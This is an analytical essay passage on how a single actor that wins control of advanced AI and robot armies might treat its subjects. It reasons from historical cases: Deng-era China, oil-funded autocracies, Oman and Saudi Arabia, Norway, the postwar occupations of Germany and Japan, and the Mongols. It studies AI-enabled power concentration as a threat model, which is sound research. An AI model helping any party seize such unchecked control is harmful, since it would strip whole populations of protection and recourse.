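Deng Xiaoping, who became China's most powerful leader at the end of 1978, loosened control a great deal and then stopped. Under him, farmers returned to working their own plots and selling what they grew, private businesses reappeared, students went abroad, and officials took less interest in what people wore or listened to. According to Svolik, the party's formal rules didn't constrain Deng because no one around him matched his standing. He was still far from an unchecked victor, since he had powerful rivals abroad and needed his army.

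Deng never extended the loosening to political power. In 1979 the authorities closed the Democracy Wall in Beijing, where people had been putting up political posters, and a court sentenced the activist Wei Jingsheng to 15 years in prison. When students occupied Tiananmen Square in the spring of 1989 and demanded political reform, he supported martial law. On the night of 3 June the army fought its way into the centre of the city, killing hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

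This is roughly what the overthrow calculation predicts. A farmer who sells his own crops makes the country richer and is very unlikely to bring down the government, but a hundred thousand students in the capital might. Deng also had personal reasons to fear student movements. Mao had purged him twice, and in 1968 his son was paralysed by a fall from a window while in Red Guard custody.

It is hard to predict from Deng's record how an unchecked victor would behave. Deng freed the farmers partly because the party needed economic growth to survive, and a victor with robots wouldn't need the farmers. He crushed the students because they frightened him, and they might not frighten the victor. But China's later history shows that wealth alone doesn't remove this fear. Its economy grew about eightfold between 1989 and 2011, and by 2011, according to Xu, it was spending more on internal security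 than on its army.

Deng's orders also had to go through people who could refuse. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, declined to lead his troops into Beijing. He went to prison for it, and other commanders led their troops in. A victor with a robot army could let the students stay in the square for years, since they would be no threat, or could clear it in an hour without relying on generals who might refuse.

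## How rulers behave when their wealth does not depend on their people

Deng Xiaoping let farmers sell their own crops because his party needed economic growth. Other rulers have made concessions for similar reasons. Charles I governed England without Parliament for eleven years and recalled it in 1640 only because he needed money for a war against the Scots. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, after conscripting millions of them. If rulers grant rights because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, a ruler whose machines produce everything and do all the fighting no longer has that reason to grant them.

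*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on taxes benefits from good schools, honest courts and a fairly free press because these make its people more productive. Educated workers can also bargain for more. If AI earns the money instead, schools bring the government no return. Many parents would still want human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to pay teachers' salaries. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

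*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest rather than his kindness. It argues that machine owners have needed workers until now because machines only multiplied what each worker produced. If 10,000 people owned all the AI and robots, they could trade with one another and ignore everyone else, whose strikes and revolts would achieve nothing. David Duvenaud and his co-authors call a slow version of this process "gradual disempowerment". They worry that it would weaken both formal controls such as voting and the influence people have because institutions need them.

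A commenter on the essay doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive about 60 percent of national income. If workers received none, the commenter argued, citizens would still have votes, and their government could force the owners of AI to pay taxes. Obedient machines might even follow the legal chain of command more reliably than soldiers do. This is a good argument about a working democracy, but people under an unchecked victor would have no meaningful vote.

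Rulers' need for workers has also given them reasons to be cruel, as in Russian serfdom and Leopold II's Congo. That need protects workers best when they can refuse to work or find another employer. A software engineer would therefore lose far more bargaining power to AI than a serf would have.

Drago and Laine's case relies partly on competition between states. A country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind one that didn't. An unchecked victor would have no rivals, so it would lose this reason to neglect people, as well as the reasons to look after them. Drago and Laine accept that abundance might leave people comfortable, but reply that greed has no natural limit and that nobody could do anything about a single ruler who turned out to be corrupt.

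### Oil and democracy

Some governments already earn most of their money without much help from their people. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most sell oil, which a small workforce can produce in large quantities. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the usual theory by adapting the American colonists' slogan to "no taxation, no representation".

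Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) and tested whether its fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for its earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population and long-standing OECD membership. Fuel exports equal to about 45 percent of the economy, as in Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the dependence argument, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them or their employers rather than straight to the state.

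Ross considered three explanations. Under the rentier effect, a government with oil money taxes people lightly, buys their support and keeps independent groups from forming. Under the repression effect, it spends the money on soldiers and police. Under the modernization effect, oil makes a country rich without moving its people into factories and offices, where they would gain skills and bargaining power.

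To test the first two, he added measures of taxation, spending and military strength to his model. If oil worked through one of them, adding that measure should have reduced oil's own estimated effect.

| Measure added | Link with democracy | Change in oil's estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from personal, corporate and sales taxes | Positive | 17% smaller |
| Government consumption | Negative | 7% smaller |
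| Government's share of the economy | Negative | None |
| Military spending | Negative, but weak | 6% smaller |
| Size of the armed forces | Negative | 7% larger |

None of these explains much of the effect. The evidence for the modernization effect was also mixed. Countries with more people in industry were more democratic, but Ross found only weak signs that oil kept people out of industrial jobs. His evidence that oil states were less democratic was therefore stronger than his evidence for why.

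Oil also harmed democracy less in richer countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. The country would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its income per person was $800 before the discovery, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

We can't tell from Ross's equation whether enormous wealth from AI would cancel the curse. Taken literally, the equation implies that it would, because a thousandfold rise in income would add about 6.4 points, while living entirely off oil exports would take away only about 3.5. But no country in his data came anywhere near such an income. Also, income may favour democracy because rich countries have usually had many skilled workers whom the government needs, and AI would raise income without creating those workers.

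### When the money reached the rulers

In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea that oil holds back democracy. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it had much oil, so comparing it with Sweden might lead us to blame oil for a lack of democracy that came before it. Haber and Menaldo instead compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no such general tendency. Ross had already found that the effect of oil in his own study lost statistical significance when he used a similar method.

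Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that researchers could learn very little from most of those two centuries. In 1918 Mexico became the first country to produce even $100 of oil per person, and only four countries were producing that much in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the oil profits in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the money began to reach the rulers.

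Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data by period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with more than $500 of oil per person as producers. Lall later found support for their conclusion after estimating missing figures instead of discarding incomplete records.

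This timing is some of the best evidence for the dependence argument, because oil began to hold back democracy around the time that rulers took control of the oil money. Other things were changing too, and Political Violence at a Glance raises the end of the Cold War as a possible cause. Perhaps poor dictators lost the superpowers' support and had to bargain with their people, while those with oil could fund themselves. If so, the rulers who conceded least would still have been those who didn't need anyone else's money.

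The effect also seems to work in reverse, with rulers sharing more power as they lose the oil income that had let them avoid it. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose output had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after production peaked, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend elsewhere, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. A victor's AI would keep improving, so the victor would probably never face that pressure to share power.

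### Oil and repression

Oil states also do worse on physical abuse. Democracy scores don't show this directly, because they mainly measure who holds power, and a ruler could keep all of it without torturing anyone. Among 141 countries between 1977 and 1999, the governments of those that earned more than a third of their export income from fuel killed, tortured, imprisoned and abducted more of their people for political reasons, even after allowing for democracy, income, war and violent dissent.

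One explanation is that a government loses revenue when it kills or jails a taxpayer, and frightened citizens may pay less willingly. An oil-funded government loses much less. In the earlier overthrow calculation, lost taxes would be part of *k*, the cost of repression, and a victor with robots would lose no taxes. But this evidence comes mostly from comparing different countries, so Haber and Menaldo's objection applies here too. Older habits of government, rather than oil, may explain the repression.

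Desha Girod, Megan Stewart and Meir Walters studied what happened after governments cracked down on mass protest movements between 1945 and 2006. Crackdowns by dictators without oil were more likely to provoke further protest, while oil-rich dictators were better able to end protests by force. Oil may therefore make repression more effective as well as less expensive.

The economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found a cleaner test in Colombia's civil war, because world markets set the prices of the country's two largest exports, coffee and oil. When the price of coffee collapsed in the late 1990s, violence rose more in districts that grew more coffee. When the price of oil rose, violence rose more in the oil districts. Coffee needs many workers, so a lower price cuts wages, and people give up less by joining an armed group (the opportunity-cost effect). Oil needs few workers, so a higher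 price gives armed groups more to steal without doing much to improve ordinary people's jobs (the rapacity effect).

Once one side had won, jobless people might have little to lose by rebelling, but they would have no chance of success. Nobody outside the ruling group could fight over the AI's output either. Colombia is therefore a better guide to the struggle before that victory, when several factions might still hope to seize the machines.

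### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Autocrats with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman under Sultan Qaboos with Equatorial Guinea under Teodoro Obiang. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's small circle kept the money.

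The comparison somewhat favors Qaboos, because Oman had exported oil since 1967 and Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the 1990s. But Obiang could still have done far more. Five percent of $8,000 is $400 per person a year, several times what most African governments spend on health, and his circle would have kept the other 95 percent. This is a serious problem for the view that rulers will save lives once doing so takes only a small share of their wealth.

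Eibl and Hertog expect most oil-rich rulers to behave like Obiang, because they gain little money from a healthy, educated population and may fear what it would demand. They think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Qaboos had good reason to win people over because he took power in 1970 during a rebellion in Dhofar, in southern Oman.

If that is right, Omanis owed their hospitals partly to the rebels. Drago and Laine doubt that people could rely on such threats once governments had AI surveillance and armed drones. A ruler who made concessions out of fear could also withdraw them when the danger passed.

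### Saudi Arabia in 2011

In January and February 2011, mass protests brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia responded by promising about $130 billion, or roughly $7,000 for each citizen. The money would pay for half a million homes, unemployment benefits, bonuses for state employees and grants to religious institutions. It would also pay for 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which controlled the police.

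On 5 March the ministry banned all demonstrations, and the country's senior clerics declared them un-Islamic. Activists had called for a protest in Riyadh on 11 March, but police filled the streets and almost nobody came. Khaled al-Johani, a teacher, came and told a BBC crew that he wanted freedom and democracy. The authorities arrested him and held him for more than a year. In the Eastern Province, which has most of the country's oil and much of its Shia minority, protests continued, and security forces killed more than a dozen people over the next two years. In 2016 the government executed Nimr al-Nimr, a Shia cleric who had supported the protesters.

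Abdullah could afford both to pay people and to police them, combining Ross's rentier and repression effects. His government already had more than $400 billion in foreign reserves, but it announced this package only after crowds had overthrown two of his fellow rulers. The timing suggests that fear motivated much of the generosity as well as the arrests, so a victor who didn't fear being overthrown might neither pay people nor arrest them.

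Women's rights followed a similar pattern. Drago and Laine observe that Saudi Arabia began to reform its treatment of women as it tried to reduce its reliance on oil, which required more of its people to work. In June 2018 the government let women drive so that they could commute. A few weeks earlier, it had arrested several of the women who had campaigned for the right to drive. It didn't want anyone to think that their campaign had succeeded.

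### Norway

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, when it was already rich and had been a democracy for generations, and it has remained both. Its state investment fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The government normally spends only about the fund's expected return, so most of the wealth remains for later generations.

In a 2025 online debate about whether AI would destroy democracy, one participant cited Norway as evidence that it might not. He thought that if oil grew to 95 percent of Norway's economy, the country would stay democratic, and its poorest tenth would live better than the richest tenth of any major Western country today. He also argued that people have less reason to stage a coup when there is enough to make everybody rich.

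Another participant answered that countries like Nigeria and Congo were far more common than countries like Norway. The first replied that neither Nigeria nor Congo had been a rich democracy when it began to earn money from its resources. Norway was the only country he knew of that had been, and it had stayed democratic. He admitted that a single case was weak evidence, and that Norway's oil income was far below 95 percent of its economy.

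Other research strengthens his case a little. Ross found that large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Britain or the United States either. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. They also quote the economist Steinar Holden, who warned that other countries might find Norway hard to copy because it already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press.

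But Norway's government still needs its people's taxes. Drago and Laine put oil's share of state revenue at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, so Norwegian taxpayers keep much of the influence that Saudis lack. Norway is therefore better evidence about whether a democracy could receive a great deal of AI income without falling to an unchecked ruler than about how such a ruler would behave.

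If Norway won control of superintelligence, Norwegians could still vote out their government, but a farmer in Malawi would have no check on either that government or the voters who chose it. Norwegians give an unusually large share of their income in foreign aid, but they have never offered the rest of the world a share in their oil fund.

### How oil differs from AI

Oil runs out, and its price can collapse before then. An oil-rich ruler therefore has some reason to educate people whose work might support the state later, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. A victor with AI would not have this reason, so in this respect a comparison with oil states probably makes the victor look kinder than it would be.

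Foreign rivals also complicate the comparison. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 partly for its oil, and American-led forces drove it out. Gulf rulers buy weapons and seek powerful allies, who may ask them to imprison fewer people or may stay silent. A victor would need no foreign protection and could ignore foreign criticism, but it would also have no reason to treat critics as agents of an enemy.

Oil-rich rulers also need people to enforce their orders. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues, but he fled in January 1979 after a year of protests, and the following month his generals declared the army neutral. Every ruler in these studies had some reason to fear the same, so we can't tell how much they would have repressed their people if they had depended on nobody and feared nobody.

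Finally, even the richest oil states are poor compared with a world that produces a thousand times as much as ours. Obiang's circle gained noticeably by keeping money that might have gone to clinics, while a victor whose wants can be satisfied would gain almost nothing by doing the same. Equatorial Guinea is therefore strong evidence that a greedy ruler may let children die to become richer, but weaker evidence that he would do so when already too rich to notice the difference.

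### A fairer test

A sharp rise in the world oil price gives many autocrats extra money at once, whether or not their people are restless. Researchers could compare how rulers who feared unrest and rulers who felt secure spent it. Spending on people with almost no influence, such as severely disabled children, would be the most revealing, because they are unlikely to pay much tax or join a rebellion. If secure rulers helped them as much as frightened ones did, the dependence argument would be wrong about material comfort. If only frightened rulers spent more on anyone, optimists would have to explain why a victor would be different. To test the argument about liberty, researchers could also check whether secure rulers released political prisoners.

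Sultan Qaboos of Oman had largely defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976, yet he went on expanding public services for decades. He may have done so because he cared about his people or because he remembered how the rebellion had started. In 2011, when Omanis joined the protests spreading across the region, he promised 50,000 new jobs, and his police arrested hundreds of demonstrators.

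## How past victors treated the people they defeated

Qaboos was winning over people he already ruled. An unchecked victor would also rule people it had just beaten, so it also helps to look at how past victors treated defeated enemies. None of those victors was both unchecked and free of scarcity. The United States was very rich in 1945, but it was constrained by a powerful rival abroad and by voters and courts at home. The Mongols at their height met few armies that could stop them, but they lived on tribute and plunder. Germany after 1945 is the best case to start with, because four victors each ruled part of the same country.

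### A defeated enemy

In April 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff of the United States, then the richest country in the world, sent their commander in Germany an order known as JCS 1067. The text, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images as *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* (1945), required him to occupy Germany "as a defeated enemy nation", not to liberate it. With few exceptions, he could do nothing to revive its economy. He was to prevent starvation, widespread disease and any unrest that might endanger his troops, but not to raise German living standards above those of any neighbouring ally.

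The same order required him to allow freedom of speech, the press and worship where this didn't harm military interests, and to prepare for an eventual German democracy. Nazi and militarist ideas stayed illegal, and Germans needed American permission for any political activity. American planners withheld comfort but promised a fair amount of liberty, which is the reverse of what Delaney expects under the CCP. They made that promise while the Soviet Union was still their ally, so the Cold War can't explain it.

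At first Washington also kept American relief agencies from helping German civilians. President Harry Truman later let them in and approved food imports, but by May and June 1946 the ordinary ration in the American zone had still fallen to about 1,180 calories a day. *Weapon of War, Tool of Peace* (O'Connell 2019) gives several motives for Truman's decision. Lucius Clay, the general who ran the zone, warned that hungry Germans would take more soldiers to control. A senator appealed to Christian charity, and American farmers had food to spare. Ordinary soldiers had already shown some kindness. On Christmas Eve 1945, two officers who had saved their sweet rations for weeks rode a subway line from end to end, giving chocolate to every child who got on.

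Clay had another reason to help the Germans recover. In the *Lucius D. Clay Oral History Interview* (1974), he recalled that JCS 1067 was unworkable because Germans without an economy could never pay for the food they needed. He and his colleagues gradually weakened the policy through a series of small exceptions. But this reason depended on scarcity. A victor with AI could easily feed Germany forever without letting it reopen any factories, so letting Germans support themselves would be less urgent.

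Washington replaced JCS 1067 in July 1947. The new directive, printed in USFET's *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947), was based on the idea that a prosperous Europe needed a productive Germany. It kept Germany disarmed, but it let Germans raise their living standards and choose the final form of their democracy, and it restricted arrests without charge.

Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave or lent $13.3 billion to 16 European countries between 1948 and 1952, about 1 percent of American output in those years. West Germany got $1.39 billion, while Britain, with about as many people, got more than twice that. Including earlier relief, American aid to Germany from 1946 to 1952 came to $4.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was roughly 0.2 percent of American output. West Germany eventually repaid a third of this aid, and the total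 does not account for what Germans paid to house and feed the occupying troops.

### What the Soviet Union took

The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war, and it took what it could from its zone. Its engineers dismantled factories and shipped them east, and later it took a share of what the remaining factories made. The CIA's *GDR Reparations to the USSR* puts the total for 1945 to 1951 at 31.6 billion East German marks, though the figures before 1950 are estimates. This was about 1,700 marks per inhabitant, or five to six months' wages at 1950 rates. The historian Adam Tooze's *The Marshall Plan Revisited* quotes a comparison by David Reynolds, in which the United States put about $13 billion into Western Europe between 1948 and 1951, while the Soviet Union took about $14 billion out of Eastern Europe between 1948 and 1953.

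These transfers probably mattered less to later prosperity than their size would lead one to expect. Tooze recounts Alan Milward's argument that Western Europe was already recovering before the Marshall Plan and that most countries could have managed without it if they had put up with poor food for longer. Ritschl and Vonyó (2014) find in *The roots of economic failure* that the loss of factories alone can't explain why East Germany fell behind. People may benefit less from a victor's gifts than from the freedom to run their own economy.

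The Soviet authorities were quicker than the Americans to restore some political freedom in Germany, allowing parties in June 1945, two months before the Americans did. But the communists proved unpopular, and in April 1946 the authorities made the Social Democrats in their zone merge with the communists. In the western sectors of Berlin, where members could vote on the merger, 82 percent rejected it. The merged party won less than 20 percent of the Berlin vote that October, and East Germans did not get another free election until 1990. Soviet secret police also held about 122,000 Germans in camps, where some 43,000 died, mostly of hunger and disease. The Americans also interned around 100,000 people without trial, but far fewer died and most were free within three years.

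### Wealth, politics or rivalry

The Soviet Union was poorer than the United States, had suffered far more and had a different political system, so we can't learn which difference mattered by comparing only those two. Adding Britain and France helps separate the effect of wealth from that of the political system, because they were democracies with little money.

| Occupier | Condition in 1945 | Food and goods | Contested elections in its zone |
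|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rich, hardly damaged | Sent food, then recovery aid | Yes |
| Britain | Deep in debt | Bought food for its zone | Yes |
| France | Looted under German occupation | Took food, timber and machinery | Yes |
| Soviet Union | Devastated | Took factories and goods | Only in 1946 |

Britain began rationing bread at home in July 1946, which it had never done during the war. Yet that November, while living partly on an American loan, it was buying American grain for Germany, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1946). Its generosity had limits, since a ration cut to about 1,000 calories in March 1946 had caused riots in Hamburg. But the grain purchases suggest that a victor doesn't need great wealth to feed its enemies.

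In occupied Germany, France was closer to the Soviet Union in how it took goods, but closer to Britain in how it handled elections. Germany had plundered both France and the Soviet Union, so grievance and need seem to explain the looting better than communism does. The victors' political systems explain the elections better, because all three democracies held them and the one dictatorship soon stopped. If this pattern held for an unchecked victor, abundance would remove much of the reason to take people's goods, but it would not give a dictatorship any reason to let them vote.

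Rivalry with the Soviet Union affected both American food aid to Germany and the Marshall Plan, but only the Marshall Plan depended on it. Compassion and fear of unrest had been enough to get Germans a thin ration. Rivalry doesn't explain the first food aid very well, because American and Soviet officers in Germany still worked together cordially through 1946, according to the Virginia Quarterly Review. The Marshall Plan was harder to sell, and opponents warned that it would cost every American $129. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* recounts that Truman's officials tried every argument they could find and decided that the communist threat was the most compelling. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Senate passed the plan in March by 69 votes to 17.

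The Soviet side became more generous too. In early 1947 Time magazine reported that the ruling party in the Soviet zone was promising lower reparations and an end to the "starvation" ration card. After East German workers revolted in June 1953, Moscow gave up its remaining reparations. By the 1970s it was subsidising its European allies through favourable terms of trade, by $110 billion over 15 years according to one estimate, which may be too high. The Soviet Union was still a communist dictatorship when it made these changes, so its political system had not committed it to looting.

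But having a rival next door also made East Germany less free. About 2.7 million people moved west between 1949 and 1961, when East Germany built the Berlin Wall to stop them. A victor with no rivals wouldn't need such a wall, because its subjects would have nowhere else to go.

### Japan's free press and its censors

The United States ruled Japan almost alone. In October 1945 Douglas MacArthur, the general in charge, ordered the Japanese government to free political prisoners, abolish the police who investigated people's thoughts, and let the public criticise the emperor. Women first voted in a national election in April 1946, and 39 of them won seats. MacArthur's staff drafted a new constitution in about a week. It took effect in 1947 and forbids censorship.

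His own censors kept working for two more years. They stopped newspapers from criticising the occupation or the Allies, and they suppressed many descriptions of what the atomic bombs had done to people. Editors couldn't mention the censorship. Japan's wartime censors had often left visible gaps in a page, but the Americans made editors close them up. The historian John Dower writes that the American censors also spot-checked 330 million pieces of mail.

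The occupiers had a serious reason for some of this, since militarists had led Japan into a disastrous war and might have tried to return. But much of it only protected the occupiers' reputation. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither Japan nor Germany had a resistance movement. Even a democratic victor with little to fear from its subjects read their letters and hid criticism of itself, which counts against the hope that security alone would lead a victor to allow free speech.

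As the Cold War grew, Japan got more help and less political freedom. From 1948 American aid was meant to rebuild the economy as well as feed people. It reached $2.2 billion by 1952, of which Japan repaid $490 million. MacArthur banned a general strike planned for February 1947, and in 1950 he encouraged a purge in which more than 20,000 suspected communists and sympathisers lost their jobs. Rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the United States a reason both to make the Japanese richer and to silence some of them, and a victor without rivals would not have that reason to do either.

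General MacArthur had enormous power over the Japanese during the occupation, but President Truman could remove him, and did in 1951 over the war in Korea. The Americans gave Japan back its independence in 1952, but kept military bases there and held Okinawa until 1972.

### Why a winner might limit itself

The United States also shared some power with the countries it helped. Through the NATO alliance, formed in 1949, it promised to defend weaker states and gave them a say in joint decisions. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry tried to explain such choices in *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. He argues that the strongest state after a great war can dominate the others, leave them to themselves, or join them in institutions that restrict everyone, including itself.

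A victor may choose institutions that limit its own power because it expects its lead to shrink. If it limits itself while it is strong, weaker states have less to fear and may accept an order that will still suit the victor after they catch up. It also spends less on forcing them to obey. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make more believable promises of restraint, because foreigners can watch them make decisions and lobby them to change course.

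Suppose, for example, that a state could take 100 a year from its allies by force, but expects its lead to last only 20 years, after which they would give it nothing. Over 50 years it would collect 2,000. If it accepted limits, they might willingly give 60 a year throughout, or 3,000 in total. If the lead lasted all 50 years, force would bring in 5,000. But if force cost 50 a year to apply, the state would keep only 2,500, still less than it would receive through restraint.

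AI could make a victor's lead permanent and the use of force nearly free, and Ikenberry's argument would then barely apply to an unchecked victor. West Germany regained most of its sovereignty in 1955, the year it joined NATO, largely because the Americans wanted German soldiers to help defend Europe. A victor with a robot army wouldn't need other countries' soldiers, so it would lack that reason to restore a defeated country's sovereignty.

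Limits on power might still appeal to a ruling party whose members fear one another, or to a ruler who distrusts his heirs. A victor might also value willing consent for its own sake, and it couldn't get that by force. But these reasons apply mainly to people the victor fears or whose opinion it cares about, and most of its subjects may not be among them.

### The Mongols and their taxpayers

The Mongols conquered much of Asia in the 13th century and had little interest in what their subjects believed. They let cities and kingdoms choose whether to submit. The ruler of the Uyghurs submitted in 1209 and kept his throne, and Uyghurs became scribes and officials of the empire. Nishapur, in Persia, resisted, and a defender killed Genghis Khan's son-in-law. When the city fell in 1221, the Mongols killed nearly everyone in it, sparing some craftsmen whose skills they wanted.

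The Mongols massacred people in some cities to frighten others into surrendering, because there were perhaps a million Mongols, too few to besiege every city. A victor with a robot army could take every city without frightening anyone first. The Mongols believed that Heaven had given them the world to rule, and in 1246 the Great Khan Güyük ordered the Pope to come and submit. But they let people who submitted worship much as they liked, and they exempted Buddhist, Christian, Daoist and Muslim clergy from many taxes.

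The Mongols were also tolerant partly because they needed money. Around 1230, some Mongol nobles proposed getting rid of the farmers of northern China and turning their fields into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the Great Khan Ögedei, answered that the farmers could pay 500,000 ounces of silver a year, along with silk and grain. Ögedei let him try, and the taxes came in. The farmers survived because the Mongols wanted this revenue. AI-made abundance would remove the need for taxes, but people would still compete for land.

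Around 1280 Kublai Khan, Genghis's grandson, took offence when Muslim guests refused meat at his table and banned their way of slaughtering animals. According to the Persian historian Rashid al-Din, he lifted the ban about seven years later, after officials told him that Muslim merchants had stopped coming and that he was losing their customs duties.

### The cases history leaves out

In an online debate about fanaticism, one participant cited the Mongols as evidence that a great imbalance of power is dangerous whatever the stronger side believes. Another replied that few wars between states broke out from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had an enormous lead in power. That period is also the closest thing to a test of how a rich victor behaves without an equal rival.

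After the Soviet Union collapsed, the rich donor countries cut their aid from 0.33 percent of national income in 1992 to 0.22 percent in 1997, although most of them were getting richer. This suggests that rivalry with the Soviet Union had motivated some of their aid. But after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it set aside $35.7 billion for the country in less than four years. The Congressional Research Service calculates that, after inflation, this was about a fifth more than Germany received in seven years after the Second World War. The United States had become much richer since then, so the larger sum was a smaller share of its income, only about 0.07 percent of output. Much of the aid also served America's own need for order, since 44 percent of it was for Iraqi security forces, who were fighting an insurgency.

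Sorting victors by whether they were rich, whether they were democracies and whether they had a strong rival gives eight kinds. The cases here cover five, with only one or two examples of each. None of these victors was a rich dictatorship, with or without a rival, which is the kind Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear most. The cases give some reason to think that a victor's politics affect liberty more than its wealth does, but they can't show how a dictatorship would behave once it had everything it wanted.

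With so few examples, one person's opinions can also look like a general rule. In September 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt initialled a plan by his treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, to turn Germany into a mainly agricultural country. Roosevelt soon backed away from it, but JCS 1067 kept some of its harshness. He died in April 1945, and Clay thought Truman had never believed in destroying Germany. Americans might have been slower to feed the Germans if Roosevelt had lived another two years.

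In occupied Iraq, checks on American power also helped expose and punish abuse. In late 2003, while the United States was paying to repair Iraqi power stations, American guards were torturing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad. A soldier gave investigators a disc of the guards' photographs, CBS broadcast some of them in April 2004, and military courts convicted eleven soldiers.

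## Whether competition for status survives abundance

The guards at Abu Ghraib who abused prisoners took no land or money from them. Some said that interrogators had asked them to soften the men up, but that doesn't explain why they grinned for photographs beside naked captives. Some of them apparently enjoyed ranking above their prisoners. If an unchecked victor enjoyed ranking above others too, making everyone rich wouldn't remove the motive, because other people would still have to rank below the victor.

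### One house on the hill

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He argued that economic growth can give everyone food and washing machines, but not things whose value depends on other people going without. Crowds spoil some of these goods, such as a quiet beach. Others, such as the leadership of a party, stay scarce because only one person can hold each at a time. He compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

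Growth can make this competition fiercer, because people who have enough of everything else can spend more on getting ahead. Suppose ten families live in a town with one house on a hill, and each year the owner lets it to the highest bidder. Nine families earn $50,000 each and the tenth earns $60,000. Each spends $40,000 on ordinary comforts and can bid the rest. The nine can each offer $10,000, so the tenth family gets the house for slightly more. If every income rises tenfold while spending on comforts only doubles, the nine can each offer $420,000. The tenth family still gets the house, but its rent rises from about 17 percent of its income to about 70 percent.

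David Althaus, a researcher who has written about ideological fanaticism, thinks that "zero-sum status games could become more prevalent" as scarcity recedes. He doubts that America's bitter politics shows this is already happening, because the United States is very unequal and has a weaker safety net than most rich democracies, so many Americans still have material reasons to be angry.

### What people say they would choose

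In a 1998 study, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. According to Harvard Magazine, 48 percent turned down the larger income because it meant earning less than others. In another version of the survey, 33 percent chose the smaller income at these amounts, but 48 percent did when all the incomes were four times as high. This is consistent with rank mattering more to people as they get richer.

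Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. About 33 percent would rather get €3,000 a month while others got €2,000 than get €4,000 while others got €6,000. Only 25 percent would accept less leisure in order to have more of it than others. People who often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose the higher rank, as were people satisfied with their income, although the link with satisfaction was weak. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a Swedish study in which people cared a lot about relative income and cars but not about relative leisure or car safety.

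The choices in these surveys were hypothetical, and *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that people's real choices show they care about what their income buys, not how it compares with other people's. Migration supports this. In the early 2000s thousands of Filipino doctors retrained as nurses so that they could work abroad, accepting a lower professional rank for much better pay. But they may have cared more about their rank among relatives and neighbours at home, which a nurse's salary from Chicago could raise.

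### Paying to make others poorer

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) ran an experiment with real money. The 116 players placed bets in groups of four, and two players in each group got extra money only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. The favoured players had about £11 each at this point, and the others had about £6. Everyone could then pay between 2p and 25p per pound to destroy other players' money anonymously. Nobody could gain money by doing this, yet 62.5 percent of players did it, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Raising the price did little to deter them.

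The players mostly targeted those who were richer, which suggests envy or a sense of unfairness. An unchecked victor would have nobody richer to envy, so the richest players are a better guide to its behaviour. They destroyed about as much money as the poorest players did, but many of the richest probably expected to lose their own money anyway. One player who had received the gift and won the most money explained that he knew the others would come for him, "So I fried them first". An unchecked victor would have no such attack to fear, and so would lack that reason to destroy what others have.

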